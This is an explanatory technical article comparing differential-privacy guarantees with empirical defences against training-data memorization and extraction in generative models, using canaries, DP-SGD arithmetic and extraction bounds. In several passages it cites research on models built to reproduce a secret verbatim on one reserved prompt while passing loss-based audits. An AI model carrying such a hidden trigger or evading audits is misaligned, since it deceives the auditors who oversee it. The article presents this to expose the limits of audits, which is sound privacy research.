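# Differential privacy and empirical defences against memorization in generative models: what each does and does not guarantee

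## Memorization, extraction and the definition of differential privacy

Generative models produce text, images or other media after training on many examples. Most of their output is new, but some of it copies the training data closely or exactly, which matters when the data include private emails, medical notes or copyrighted books. Developers limit this copying in two broad ways. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical property of a training procedure that provably limits how much any single record can affect the resulting model. Empirical defences are practical measures, such as deleting repeated texts before training or blocking outputs that match a training text, and the evidence that they work comes from tests. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) note in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical survey from Google, that people in machine learning sometimes use "privacy" as shorthand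 for DP and sometimes call a model private merely because it withstood a few attacks.

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to rewrite rough drafts, meaning that they trained already capable models further on this narrow task. They planted invented emails in the fine-tuning data, such as one that closes with the sender's name, Noel Adler, and the line "Four-digit code: 2893". A record planted to test whether a model leaks it is called a canary. The researchers assigned the code themselves, and a blind guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, so a model that produces 2893 after Adler's name very probably got it from the email.

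### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorized training data when its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store information specific to particular training records. Researchers can't simply read this information off the weights, so they look at the probability a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses the informal criterion that a model has memorized a text if it gives that specific text very high probability. There is no reason to expect a model that was never trained on Adler's email to favour any one of the 10,000 possible codes, so a model that puts most of its probability on 2893 has stored the code in some form.

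Extraction means getting a model to output a training record, or the secret part of one. It is distinct from memorization because a model can memorize a text without ever outputting it. The legal essay *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), by A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, treats copying in the output as a symptom of memorization, and argues that whether a memorized text appears depends on the design of the whole system, including its guardrails. Blocking a memorized code such as 2893 in a chatbot's replies does not remove it from the model's weights.

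The usual test for extraction splits a training text into a prefix and a suffix, commonly 50 tokens each. The tester prompts the model with the prefix and generates a continuation by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. Verbatim extraction requires the continuation to match the suffix exactly, while near-verbatim extraction allows a few edits. This choice can change the result. When Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 1 13B, a language model from Meta, with a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, the greedy continuation differed from the book by one punctuation mark. A verbatim test counts that as a failure, although the book's exact wording had a probability of 0.1431, close to the greedy version's 0.1477. Some researchers therefore calculate the probability of the suffix instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. A suffix with probability 0.5 should appear about once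 in two samples, and one with probability 0.002 about once in 500.

Inexact matches need more care when the target is a secret. The output "Code: 2-8-9-3" reveals Adler's code, 2893, despite the changed punctuation, whereas 2894 is the wrong code even though it differs by only one digit.

For short secrets there is a finer score, exposure. The tester ranks all candidate codes by the probability that the model gives them and computes

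exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true code).

With 10,000 candidates, the maximum exposure is about 13.3 bits, which the code 2893 reaches if it ranks first. A code halfway down the list scores 1 bit. Exposure can detect weak memorization that would not show up in generated text. However, it measures rank rather than the probability of recovery, and greedy decoding may not produce even a first-ranked code, so Schwarzschild and colleagues measure recovery separately.

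In membership inference, the attacker already holds a candidate record and only wants to decide whether it was in the training data. That can be harmful if the data came from, for example, the patients of one clinic. The simplest attack checks whether the model's loss on the record (its error in predicting the tokens) is unusually low. Better versions subtract a second model's loss on the same record, because some texts are easy for any model to predict. Papers often report success as the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate (TPR at low FPR), which is the share of members the attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members.

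For a large released model, that false-positive rate is hard to know. In *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) review the objection that training an otherwise identical model without the disputed record is infeasible, so nobody can tell how often the attack would have flagged the record anyway. Canaries avoid this problem because an experimenter can insert some into the training data and hold back others of exactly the same kind.

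### How models come to reproduce training data

Training a language model means adjusting its weights so that the tokens that follow in the training text become more probable. General patterns such as grammar and common phrases help predict most text, but no pattern predicts Adler's code. A model that gives 10,000 possible codes equal probability has a loss of about 13.3 bits on the correct one. Unless the surrounding text supplies the digits, the model can reduce this loss only by storing them. The gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the weights alters the loss fastest, therefore drives training towards storing them.

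Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Secret Sharer* that even a small network can memorize a number from a single sentence in its training data. They added a sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news, and trained a network of about 600,000 weights, too small to memorize the whole text. When they typed the opening of the sentence and the first three digits, the network completed the number. Overtraining doesn't explain this, because they had stopped training when the error on held-out text was at its lowest.

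Whether a model memorizes a secret also depends on the context it is given during training. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained models to turn a draft email into a rewritten version that contained a secret code. When the draft also contained the code, a model could lower its loss by copying it, and it later failed to recall the code when it was missing from the input, even after extensive repetition in training. Recall could become reliable when the researchers blacked out the code in the draft but left it in the target.

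Diffusion models, which many image generators use, can copy training images by a different mechanism. In training, the developer adds random noise to each image and the network has to predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a network that minimized this training loss perfectly would only regenerate training images, at any realistic size of training set. For a noisy input, its best estimate of the clean image is a weighted average of the training images, with the nearest ones weighted most. As the noise shrinks, one image takes almost all the weight, and generation ends on that image.

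Real networks avoid copying their training data because training stops well before the loss reaches its minimum. When Bonnaire and colleagues trained models on small greyscale photographs of faces, good images appeared after roughly 100,000 steps regardless of the size of the training set, but copying began after about 300 steps per training photograph. With 1,000 photographs, training can therefore stop between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps to get good images without copying. But with 300, copying begins at about 90,000 steps, which leaves hardly any such interval.

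### The definition of differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced DP in 2006 as a property of computations on databases, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, now publishes guidelines for evaluating claims of it. The property belongs to the algorithm that turns data into an output, here the training procedure, and not to any one finished model. Let M be a randomized algorithm, and let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, which differ in one unit of data: D contains Adler's email, D′ does not. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and for every set S of possible outputs,

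Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Suppose that 1% of training runs without the email produce a certain kind of model. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, at most 2.7% of runs with the email can produce that kind, because the probability can grow by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7. A smaller ε forces the two probabilities closer together. At ε = 0 the data have no influence on the model, so privacy is perfect but the model is useless. Ponomareva and colleagues report that analysts usually keep ε below 1 for simple statistics and relax it to 10 or less in deep learning. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000. The training procedure must also be random. If a deterministic procedure gave different models for D and D′, the model it gave for D would have probability 1 under D and 0 under D′, and no finite ε allows that difference.

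The other number, δ, is an allowance for failure. In the worst case the definition permits, every record has a chance δ of producing an output that proves its presence. With a million records and δ equal to one in a million, one record would be exposed on average, so the usual advice is to set δ far below one divided by the number of records. With the random noise used in common training methods, the guarantee does not fail this abruptly, and a smaller δ goes with a larger ε.

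The meaning of a DP guarantee depends on the choice of privacy unit, which may be a text sequence, an image, a document or everything that one person contributed. It also depends on how neighbouring datasets may differ. Under the add-or-remove rule, the guarantee limits what the model reveals about whether Adler's email was present. Under the replace-one rule, a dataset containing the email is a neighbour of one that has any other record in its place, such as the same email with a different code. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so for the same ε the replace-one guarantee is roughly twice as strong. *Beyond Membership* (2025) stresses that a DP bound holds for a given neighbouring relation. Two published values of ε are comparable only if both the relation and the unit are the same.

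Analysts typically achieve DP by adding noise in proportion to a computation's sensitivity, which is the most its result can change when one unit changes. A count of emails has sensitivity 1, but a sum of arbitrary numbers has no finite sensitivity because a single record could hold a number of any size. If the analyst first clips every number to the range from −1 to 1, the sum has sensitivity 1 under add-or-remove and 2 under replace-one.

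Three properties make the definition workable for something as complicated as a neural network.

Composition means that several DP computations on the same data are still DP when taken together, but with a weaker guarantee. In the simplest version, the ε's and δ's each add up. If a company trains two models on Adler's email, each at ε = 2, the combined guarantee is ε = 4.

Post-processing means that nothing anyone does with the output can weaken the guarantee, provided they do not go back to the private data. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* counts the ordinary use of a trained model as post-processing. If a DP procedure produced the weights, its guarantee also covers every reply the model generates from them.

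Group privacy covers several units at once, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows. If k records change together, (ε, δ) becomes (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ). Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a user with 20 training examples, each protected with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴. For the user, ε is 40 and δ is 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. This guarantee is valid but almost meaningless, because it allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of e⁴⁰, which is more than 10¹⁷. The same arithmetic applies if Adler's code appears in 20 separate emails. The remedy is to cap the number of emails per person or to make the person the privacy unit from the start.

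### One step of DP-SGD

No one knows a useful sensitivity for the training of a large network as a whole; one odd email might shift the weights a great deal. DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, deals with this by bounding every small step of training. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, write the step in one line, which in slightly simpler notation is

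noisy gradient = (1/B) · ( Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + noise ).

Here gᵢ is the gradient for example i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, C is the maximum length allowed, and B is the batch size, the number of examples in a step. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σC in every direction.

A toy model with two weights trains on a batch of three emails, with C = 1 and σ = 1. Adler's email has by far the longest gradient, as one might expect, since it contains an unpredictable number.

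| Email | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meeting request | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| A thank-you note | (0.6, −0.8) | 1 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Adler's email | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Clipping shortens Adler's gradient to length 1 and keeps its direction; the other two are already short enough. The clipped gradients sum to (1.5, 0.4). If the random noise is (−0.7, 0.5), the noisy sum is (0.8, 0.9). Dividing by three gives (0.27, 0.30), and with a learning rate of 0.1 the two weights decrease by 0.027 and 0.030.

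Without Adler's email, the clipped sum would have been (0.9, −0.4). The difference, (0.6, 0.8), has length 1, the most that any email could contribute after clipping. This maximum is the sensitivity, which the noise has to mask. Without clipping, the difference would have had length 5 for this email and could have had any length for another. The noise nearly overwhelms the signal in a batch of three, but in a batch of 5,000 the same amount of noise is spread over 5,000 examples, which is one reason DP training favours large batches.

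Each step still reveals some information, and a calculation called a privacy accountant adds it up. It tracks the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of an outcome with the email and its probability without it. In the toy step, the noisy sum (0.8, 0.9) is somewhat closer to (1.5, 0.4) than to (0.9, −0.4). With Gaussian noise, the log-ratio is 0.48, so an observer who knew the other two emails would find this outcome about 1.6 times as probable with Adler's email as without it. A different draw of noise could have produced an outcome that was more probable without the email. Over thousands of steps, these losses partly cancel, and the accountant calculates a bound that their total exceeds with probability at most δ. The calculation also includes the effect of random sampling, which leaves Adler's email out of most steps.

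Ponomareva and colleagues give an example with a million training examples, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. One pass through the data yields ε = 0.59, and a hundred passes yield 4.62, whereas adding up the ε of each pass would give 59. These figures come from a privacy accountant that tracks the full distribution of the privacy loss, which according to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) often gives the tightest known bounds. An older method, based on Rényi divergence, gives 1.2 for the single pass, although the training run is the same. A reported ε is therefore an upper bound that depends on the method of analysis, and the real leakage may be well below it.

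### The families of empirical defence

Empirical defences exist for every stage, from the raw data to the finished reply. Data cleaning removes sensitive details or removes repeated records (deduplication) before training. Changes to training keep the data but alter how the model fits them, for instance by stopping early or by further training that rewards a summary over a memorized passage. Output filters compare the model's pending output with an index of the training text and block matches. Changes to sampling perturb the prompt or the model's internal activations during generation to steer the output away from memorized material. Unlearning aims to alter a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records.

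Xiong and colleagues say every training pipeline should include data cleaning, though experiments differ on how much each empirical defence achieves. Several defences do not aim to remove what the model has stored. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) proposes a method that acts during generation, and acknowledges that the method leaves the information in the weights and does not establish comprehensive privacy protection. Exact unlearning typically means retraining from scratch without the records. Approximate unlearning takes less computation, but *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, finds no formal guarantee that the model has forgotten the records.

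### What a proof covers and what a test covers

Any attack on a released model is a computation that starts from that model, so by post-processing its result obeys the same ε and δ as the model itself. The proof does not depend on which attack is used, so the guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also holds against an attacker who knows every other email in the training set.

However, the guarantee applies only to the stated unit and the stated computation. If the unit is one email, Adler's 20 emails have only the much weaker group guarantee. If the company applied DP only during fine-tuning, it does not protect a copy of the code in the original web data. In *Five things privacy experts know about AI*, a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted argues that this rules out a guarantee for individual people in the largest datasets, because protecting people requires knowing which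 text came from whom, and that is impossible for a crawl of the open web. That seems right as long as the unit is a person. A developer can still choose a text sequence as the unit and prove a narrower guarantee.

A test covers only the attacks and records that somebody tried. The findings of Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that an auditor who planted codes only in emails whose drafts already displayed them would detect almost no memorization, and would be badly wrong about emails with the code hidden in the draft. They also found that when all the canaries appeared twice, they looked no different from codes the model had never seen, but when other canaries in the data appeared more often, those appearing twice showed clear exposure. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) build models that reproduce a text verbatim when given one reserved prompt, while the standard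 loss-based audits find nothing wrong. The case is contrived, because it requires someone who controls the training run and means to deceive, but it shows that passing those audits is not enough to certify a model.

Tests can provide evidence of actual leakage, which proofs do not. One successful extraction shows that a record can leak, whereas a large ε doesn't show whether one can. A privacy audit combines the two approaches by attacking a DP training procedure to find a lower bound on its true ε. If the accountant proves that ε ≤ 4.62 and an audit establishes that ε ≥ 1, the true value lies between 1 and 4.62. An audit result above 4.62 would mean there was a mistake in the proof or the code, barring statistical error.

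## What the theorems promise against membership tests and extraction

The definition of DP compares the probabilities of outputs, but a person whose data went into a model wants to know how often an attack can succeed. For membership inference the answer follows in one line. An attacker looks at the released model and answers "member" if it falls in some set S, for instance the set of all models whose loss on Adler's email is below a threshold. The probability that training with the email produces a model in S is the attack's true-positive rate, and the probability that training without it does so is the false-positive rate. Putting both into the definition gives

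TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

An attacker who wants to accuse only one non-member in a thousand needs an FPR of 0.1%. At ε = 2 the factor e^ε is 7.39, so the attacker can identify a member at most 0.74% of the time (δ, typically a millionth or less, hardly matters here). At ε = 8 the factor is 2,981 and the right-hand side is 298%, so the inequality sets no limit. Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second inequality, TPR ≤ 1 − e^−ε · (1 − δ − FPR), but at ε = 8 that only keeps the TPR below 99.97%. For the hundred-pass training run with ε = 4.62, the limit is about 10%.

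These rates describe what would happen if the developer trained repeatedly on the same data, whereas experiments usually measure the share of all members that an attack identifies in one model. As Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) explain in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, the DP bound holds for every choice of dataset and target record, with the rates taken over the randomness of training and of the attack. An average of 0.74% over a million records could include one record that the attack identifies every time, which a DP guarantee with ε = 2 rules out.

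The same guarantee looks much weaker if the attacker tolerates false positives. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Adler's email goes into the training data. The attacker's accuracy is then at most (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1), a formula that *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) quotes. At ε = 2 that is 88%. An attacker who reaches this limit has a true-positive rate of 88% and a false-positive rate of 12%, so this is consistent with the 0.74%.

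### Reconstruction by an attacker who knows everything else

A membership attacker already has the record. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) considers a harder task, in which the attacker must work out a training record they have never seen. This attacker knows every other training record, the training algorithm and the model's weights. The paper assumes more knowledge than most real attackers have because a defence that holds against this attacker also holds against weaker ones.

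Success need not mean a perfect copy. The analyst picks a measure of error and a threshold, so that a reconstructed photograph might count if the car's number plate is legible and the background is wrong. Let κ be the chance that the best possible guess succeeds without the model. If training satisfies DP with δ = 0 (pure DP) under the replace-one rule, an attack on the model succeeds with probability at most

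κ · e^ε.

To see why, suppose the training data contain an email with Adler's code, say 2893, and the attack outputs 2893 with some probability. By the definition of DP, replacing that email with an unrelated one can reduce this probability by a factor of at most e^ε. The model trained on the changed data contains no information about the code, so the attack can only guess. Averaged over all the codes Adler might have had, a guess is right with probability at most κ, so the real attack is right with probability at most κ · e^ε. The average is needed because an attack that always outputs 2893 is right whenever that is Adler's code, even if it ignores the model.

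Whether a given ε protects a record thus depends on how much the attacker already knows about it. Balle and colleagues show that even a large ε is enough when the unknown record consists of many numbers and the attacker has little idea of them. For example, an attacker might know only that a 28-by-28-pixel image, written as a vector of 784 numbers, has length at most 1, and want to get within a distance of 0.5 of it. A ball of radius 0.5 fills a fraction 2^−784 of the ball of radius 1, so κ is about 10^−236. With ε = 100, the factor e^ε is about 10^43, and the chance of success is still only about 10^−192. A real attacker would know more, for example that the image shows a handwritten digit. This raises κ enormously, and nobody can say exactly by how much.

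Their experiments support the same conclusion. They attacked image classifiers trained with DP on handwritten digits. Values of ε much too large to stop an informed membership attack still stopped their reconstruction attack, and the classifiers lost almost no accuracy. The experiments tested one attack on small classifiers, whereas the theorem covers every attack, but applying it requires a value for κ.

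At the opposite extreme, the attacker has narrowed the missing record down to two candidates. Balle and colleagues prove a converse for this case, which gives perhaps the clearest interpretation of ε. Suppose an attacker is 88% sure that the record is the first candidate and gives the second 12%. If seeing the model can never help such an attacker do better than guessing the first candidate, for any pair of records and any other training data, then the training procedure satisfies pure DP with ε = 2. Full DP therefore amounts to protecting a secret with only two possible values. A developer who cares only about protecting photographs or long random keys can use a weaker guarantee.

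### The extraction bound

A single ε roughly summarizes what a training procedure reveals, and a curve, f, describes it fully. Any membership attack with a false-positive rate of α must miss at least a fraction f(α) of members, so the guarantee limits its true-positive rate to 1 − f(α). If f(0.001) = 0.9926, an attack that wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand as a member misses at least 99.26% of members, and its true-positive rate is at most 0.74%.

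Kulynych and colleagues proved that the same curve limits three other kinds of attack: singling out a person's record, inferring a sensitive attribute, and reconstructing a record. In each case, the probability of success is at most 1 − f(κ). In August 2026, Che and colleagues extended the bound to extraction from language models. Their attacker may send any number of prompts, choose each one based on earlier replies, read the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and use any decoding method. The attacker then lists m candidates and wins if the secret is among them. Here κ is the probability that the best such list contains the secret when the attacker has no access to the model but knows everything else, including the rest of the training data.

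The proof turns the extraction attack into a membership test. Someone who knows Adler's code runs the attack, and answers "member" if the code appears on the attacker's list. If the model never saw the email, this happens only through a lucky guess, so the average false-positive rate is at most κ. If the model did see it, the true-positive rate is the success rate of the extraction. No membership test with a false-positive rate of κ can exceed 1 − f(κ), and neither, therefore, can the extraction. For pure DP this becomes

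extraction success ≤ the smaller of e^ε · κ and 1 − e^−ε · (1 − κ).

If Adler's code is a four-digit PIN chosen at random and the attacker has one guess, κ is 1 in 10,000. The limit is then about 0.074% at ε = 2 and about 30% at ε = 8. The second is a poor guarantee, but the same ε gave no useful limit on membership inference. If the attacker has three guesses, as at a cash machine, the limits rise to 0.22% and 89%.

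A yes/no diagnosis is far harder to protect. If both answers are equally likely, κ is already 50%. At ε = 2 the first expression is 369%, so the second applies, and it gives 1 − 0.135 × 0.5, or about 93%.

These limits depend on a realistic value of κ. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could make a release look safer than it is by assuming too low a baseline. For example, people do not choose PINs at random. If one person in twenty chose 1234, κ would be 5%, and the limit at ε = 2 would be 37% instead of 0.07%.

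### Which neighbour relation the figures use

Che and colleagues state their bound for the add-or-remove rule, and the PIN and diagnosis figures use ε as defined under that rule. They prove that the bound is the best possible under add-or-remove by constructing DP procedures that reach it. The bound also holds under replace-one, but they do not prove that it is the best possible there.

For the diagnosis, such a procedure is simple enough to check by hand. It publishes either "yes" or "no". If the patient's record is absent, it chooses between them with a fair coin toss. If the record is present, it publishes the true diagnosis with probability 93.2% and the false one with probability 6.8%. Including the record makes the false answer 7.39 times less likely, the largest change that ε = 2 permits. When the record is present, someone who believes the published answer is right 93.2% of the time.

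Under replace-one, this procedure does not satisfy DP with ε = 2. Changing the diagnosis from "no" to "yes" raises the probability of publishing "yes" from 6.8% to 93.2%, a factor of 13.8. To keep the factor down to 7.39, the procedure can tell the truth at most 88% of the time. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, quote a reconstruction bound that gives this figure directly:

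success ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/κ) + δ.

For the random PIN at ε = 8, it gives 23% instead of 30%, a small gap next to the effect of κ.

### What the whole curve adds to ε

All these figures assume pure DP and the worst curve that a given ε permits. DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, and its curve is usually much better. According to Kulynych and colleagues, reducing the curve to a single pair (ε, δ) and deriving the risk from that pair gives a needlessly pessimistic answer.

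In the simplest case, where Gaussian noise is added once to a sum, the limit is Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ), where Φ is the standard cumulative normal distribution and μ is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise. At δ = 10⁻⁶, μ = 0.45 corresponds to ε = 2 and μ = 1.53 to ε = 8.

| Highest success rate permitted | ε = 2, pure DP | ε = 2, Gaussian | ε = 8, pure DP | ε = 8, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
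| Membership, at FPR 0.1% | 0.74% | 0.41% | 99.97% | 6% |
| Random PIN, one guess | 0.07% | 0.05% | 30% | 1.4% |
| Yes/no diagnosis | 93% | 67% | 99.98% | 94% |

So ε = 8 alone gives no useful limit on membership inference, but the training procedure behind it may still have one. Because DP-SGD chooses batches at random, its curve differs somewhat from the one in the table, and software can calculate it. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, to classify the sentiment of sentences, and required that no attack gain more than 15 percentage points over its baseline. Deriving the risk from the full curve instead of the older Rényi analysis let them add less noise for the same limit, and classification accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

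They also re-examined the state-level results of the 2020 US census, which the Census Bureau published with ε = 10.6. For the same published statistics, the upper bound on an attacker's gain over the baseline is more than 99 percentage points under a standard analysis, 73 under a Rényi analysis, and 52 when the full curve is used.

### How unpredictable a secret has to be

The extraction bound can be turned round to ask which secrets a given ε protects. The natural measure is min-entropy, written H∞, which is −log₂ of the probability of the secret's most likely value. Che and colleagues show that under pure DP an attacker with m guesses succeeds with probability at most τ whenever

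H∞ ≥ ε · log₂e + log₂(m/τ).

This is the condition e^ε · κ ≤ τ written in bits. Each unit increase in ε raises the required unpredictability by 1.44 bits, and halving the acceptable risk raises it by one bit.

A random four-digit PIN has log₂(10,000), or 13.29 bits. To hold the risk to 0.1% against a single guess at ε = 2, the rule requires 2.89 + 9.97 = 12.85 bits, so the PIN passes, which agrees with the 0.07% found above. At ε = 8 the requirement rises to 21.51 bits and the PIN fails. It would pass only if the developer accepted a risk of 30%, which lowers the requirement to 13.28 bits. To meet the 0.1% target at ε = 8, a random code would need seven digits. A random 128-bit key meets that target up to ε = 81.

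The rule is safe for any distribution of the secret's values. If all values are equally likely and the acceptable risk τ is 50% or less, the rule is also exact, meaning that for any secret that falls short, some DP procedure leaks it more often than τ. Che and colleagues checked this with a procedure that releases noisy counts of text, at ε = 1 and with four guesses. The success rate crossed 10% at 6.77 bits, as the formula predicts.

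In the same experiment, when the canary had only 2.5 bits of min-entropy, they recovered it 41% of the time. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the bound for such an easy secret is 76% at ε = 1. Even without a model, the four best guesses would have contained the canary 35.5% of the time.

An objection from Liu and colleagues also concerns text that anyone could guess. They point out that DP limits how much a model adds to what an attacker could already guess, while extraction depends on the total probability that the model outputs a text. They conclude that a DP guarantee does not establish a low risk of extraction. Their formal proof compares two upper limits, so it does not by itself show that any text is extractable. But a simpler case supports their conclusion, because a procedure that ignores its training data and always outputs the same famous sentence satisfies DP with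 ε = 0.

Che and colleagues prove that a DP procedure can reveal a secret with probability above τ, for τ up to 50%, only if κ, the probability that an attacker could guess the secret, is greater than e^−ε · τ. With ε = 2 and τ = 10%, the attacker would have to be able to guess the secret more than 1.35% of the time. A well-known quotation easily meets this condition, but a random PIN does not come close. The objection therefore matters for a publisher who wants a model never to print a famous passage, but much less for Adler.

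### How copies weaken the bound

Both the PIN figures and the entropy rule depend on the secret appearing in only one privacy unit. If the unit is a single email and Adler's PIN appears in five emails, the guarantee has to cover five changes to the dataset.

Starting with no copies of the email and adding one at a time shows how the loss builds up. Each new dataset is a neighbour of the previous one, so at ε = 2 each added copy can multiply the attacker's chance by up to 7.39, until the second part of the bound applies instead.

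| Emails containing the PIN | Highest success rate permitted at ε = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 0.55% |
| 3 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 | 90.5% |

Four copies at ε = 2 are as bad as one copy at ε = 8, and a fifth leaves almost no guarantee. The usual shortcut, which multiplies ε by the number of copies and applies the bound once at ε = 10, gives 99.995%. The stepwise figure is tighter, but neither is low enough to protect a PIN. Each further copy raises the requirement by 2.89 bits, so a secret in five emails needs about 11.5 bits more than a secret in one. The same arithmetic applies to any text that recurs across privacy units, including text repeated across the training sequences of VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained with DP.

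Removing duplicates before training would restore the single-copy figure of 0.07% if it caught every copy. Making the person the privacy unit would also restore it if all five emails were Adler's.

### Memorization and extraction can come apart

DP also limits memorization itself, if one measures it by comparison. Counterfactual memorization is the difference that a record makes to the model's score on that record. The researcher trains some models with the record and others with a different record in its place, and subtracts the average score of the second group from that of the first. The score might be the average probability that the model gives to the correct digits of Adler's code. Under pure DP with the replace-one rule, and for any score between 0 and 1, Che and colleagues show that the difference is at most

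tanh(ε/2) = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

This cap is also a limit on membership tests. If a tester answers "member" with a probability equal to the score, the difference in scores is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so the cap is the largest gap between those rates that the curve f permits. At ε = 2, the gap is widest at the true-positive rate of 88% and false-positive rate of 12% found earlier, which gives a cap of 0.76. The cap is 0.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.9993 at ε = 8, where it excludes almost nothing. A score without an upper limit, such as the ordinary loss, has no cap, because one very improbable token can make it arbitrarily large.

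The cap rises when the training data contains copies of a record, but more slowly than it would if ε were multiplied by the number of copies. For two copies at ε = 1, this multiplication shortcut gives a cap of 0.76, while the exact maximum is 0.63.

Che and colleagues prove that a higher memorization score for a record does not imply that the record is easier to extract from the model, and that easier extraction does not imply a higher score. This holds when the score depends only on the probabilities the model assigns along the record's own text, as nearly all scores in practical use do.

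Their first construction hides a secret, such as a random 20-digit number, among decoys. At each position, the model gives probability ½ to the true digit and ½ to one false digit. After a false digit, it also splits its probability equally between two digits at each position, so the false paths look just like the true one. A model trained without the record would give the correct digit a probability of 1/10 on average, so the counterfactual memorization is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is substantial. But 2²⁰ numbers, about a million, fit the model equally well. Even an attacker who can read all the weights cannot tell which is the secret, and a single guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right. For a longer secret, the memorization stays at 0.4 and the chance of extraction is smaller.

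Small networks can learn this structure. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, was trained on data with four equally likely options at each of four positions. It reached a memorization score of 0.187, against 0.1875 in theory, and ranked the true sequence 26th among the 256 that fitted. Neither greedy decoding nor a list of 16 guesses recovered the true sequence. However, the data were designed to produce this result, and it is unknown whether training on ordinary text ever does.

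The second construction is the model with a reserved prompt described earlier. Extraction succeeds every time, but the memorization score is exactly zero because it is not measured on that prompt, the only input on which the model differs from one that never saw the secret.

Neither construction satisfies pure DP for any finite ε, because in each, training can produce some models only with the record or only without it. A small ε would have limited both memorization and extraction. Someone who has only measurements cannot conclude anything about one from a low score on the other.

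### How to read a large ε

Each of these results is an upper limit that holds for every attacker the theorem covers, including one with unlimited computing power. A low limit is therefore strong evidence of privacy, but a high limit is not strong evidence of a leak, because the analysis may be loose or the theorem may allow for an attacker who does not exist. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) notes that better analysis sometimes lowers the proven ε by orders of magnitude, and advises practitioners not to equate ε with real-world privacy. *Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) considers the attacker in the DP guarantee far too strong, in many settings, to guide the choice of ε. It extends the reconstruction bound of Balle and colleagues to an attacker who is uncertain about the other records too.

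Che and colleagues also measured the gap between the limit and the observed leakage. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, an open language model with 410 million weights, on text with canaries that appeared up to eight times. Without DP, counterfactual memorization rose from 0.007 for one copy to 0.55 for eight. With DP, at values of ε from 0.05 to 16, it never exceeded 0.006, and the researchers extracted nothing. At ε = 16, the limit on memorization is above 0.99999 even for a single copy, so it rules out almost no level of memorization.

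Most of these runs could not have exposed an error in the theorem because their caps were so high. Only eight settings, all with a small ε, had a cap low enough for a violation to show, and none appeared. Like any test, the runs also do not prove that a model trained at ε = 16 is safe. The 30% limit for a PIN at ε = 8 is likewise only an upper bound, and the true extraction rate could be anywhere from 0.01%, the success rate of a blind guess, to 30%.

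## What a correct differential-privacy guarantee leaves unprotected

Even with a small ε, a correctly proved and implemented guarantee limits only how much a model depends on any one unit of the data used in the private computation. The model can still reveal a person's details if they are spread over many units or appear in data outside that computation.

### One person, many units

Google's one-billion-parameter model VaultGemma has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers joined short documents and split long ones to fill the sequences, so a sequence does not correspond to a document or a person. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, and according to their technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), repeated sequences count as separate units. A phone number in a document sampled seven times therefore has only the much weaker guarantee that applies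 to a group of sequences.

A per-record guarantee also protects people unequally. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on emails from the former US energy company Enron. The median sender wrote two of the 240,173 training records, and the most prolific wrote 5,049. At ε = 1 per record, the median sender therefore has a group guarantee of ε = 2, and the most prolific sender has practically none.

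A developer can instead make the sender the unit of protection in two ways. One is to cap the number of records per sender and add enough noise to cover that many changes at once. The other is to draw a batch of senders rather than records at each training step, average the gradients over several of each sender's emails, and clip that average. Clipping puts the same limit on every sender's influence on the step, however much they wrote.

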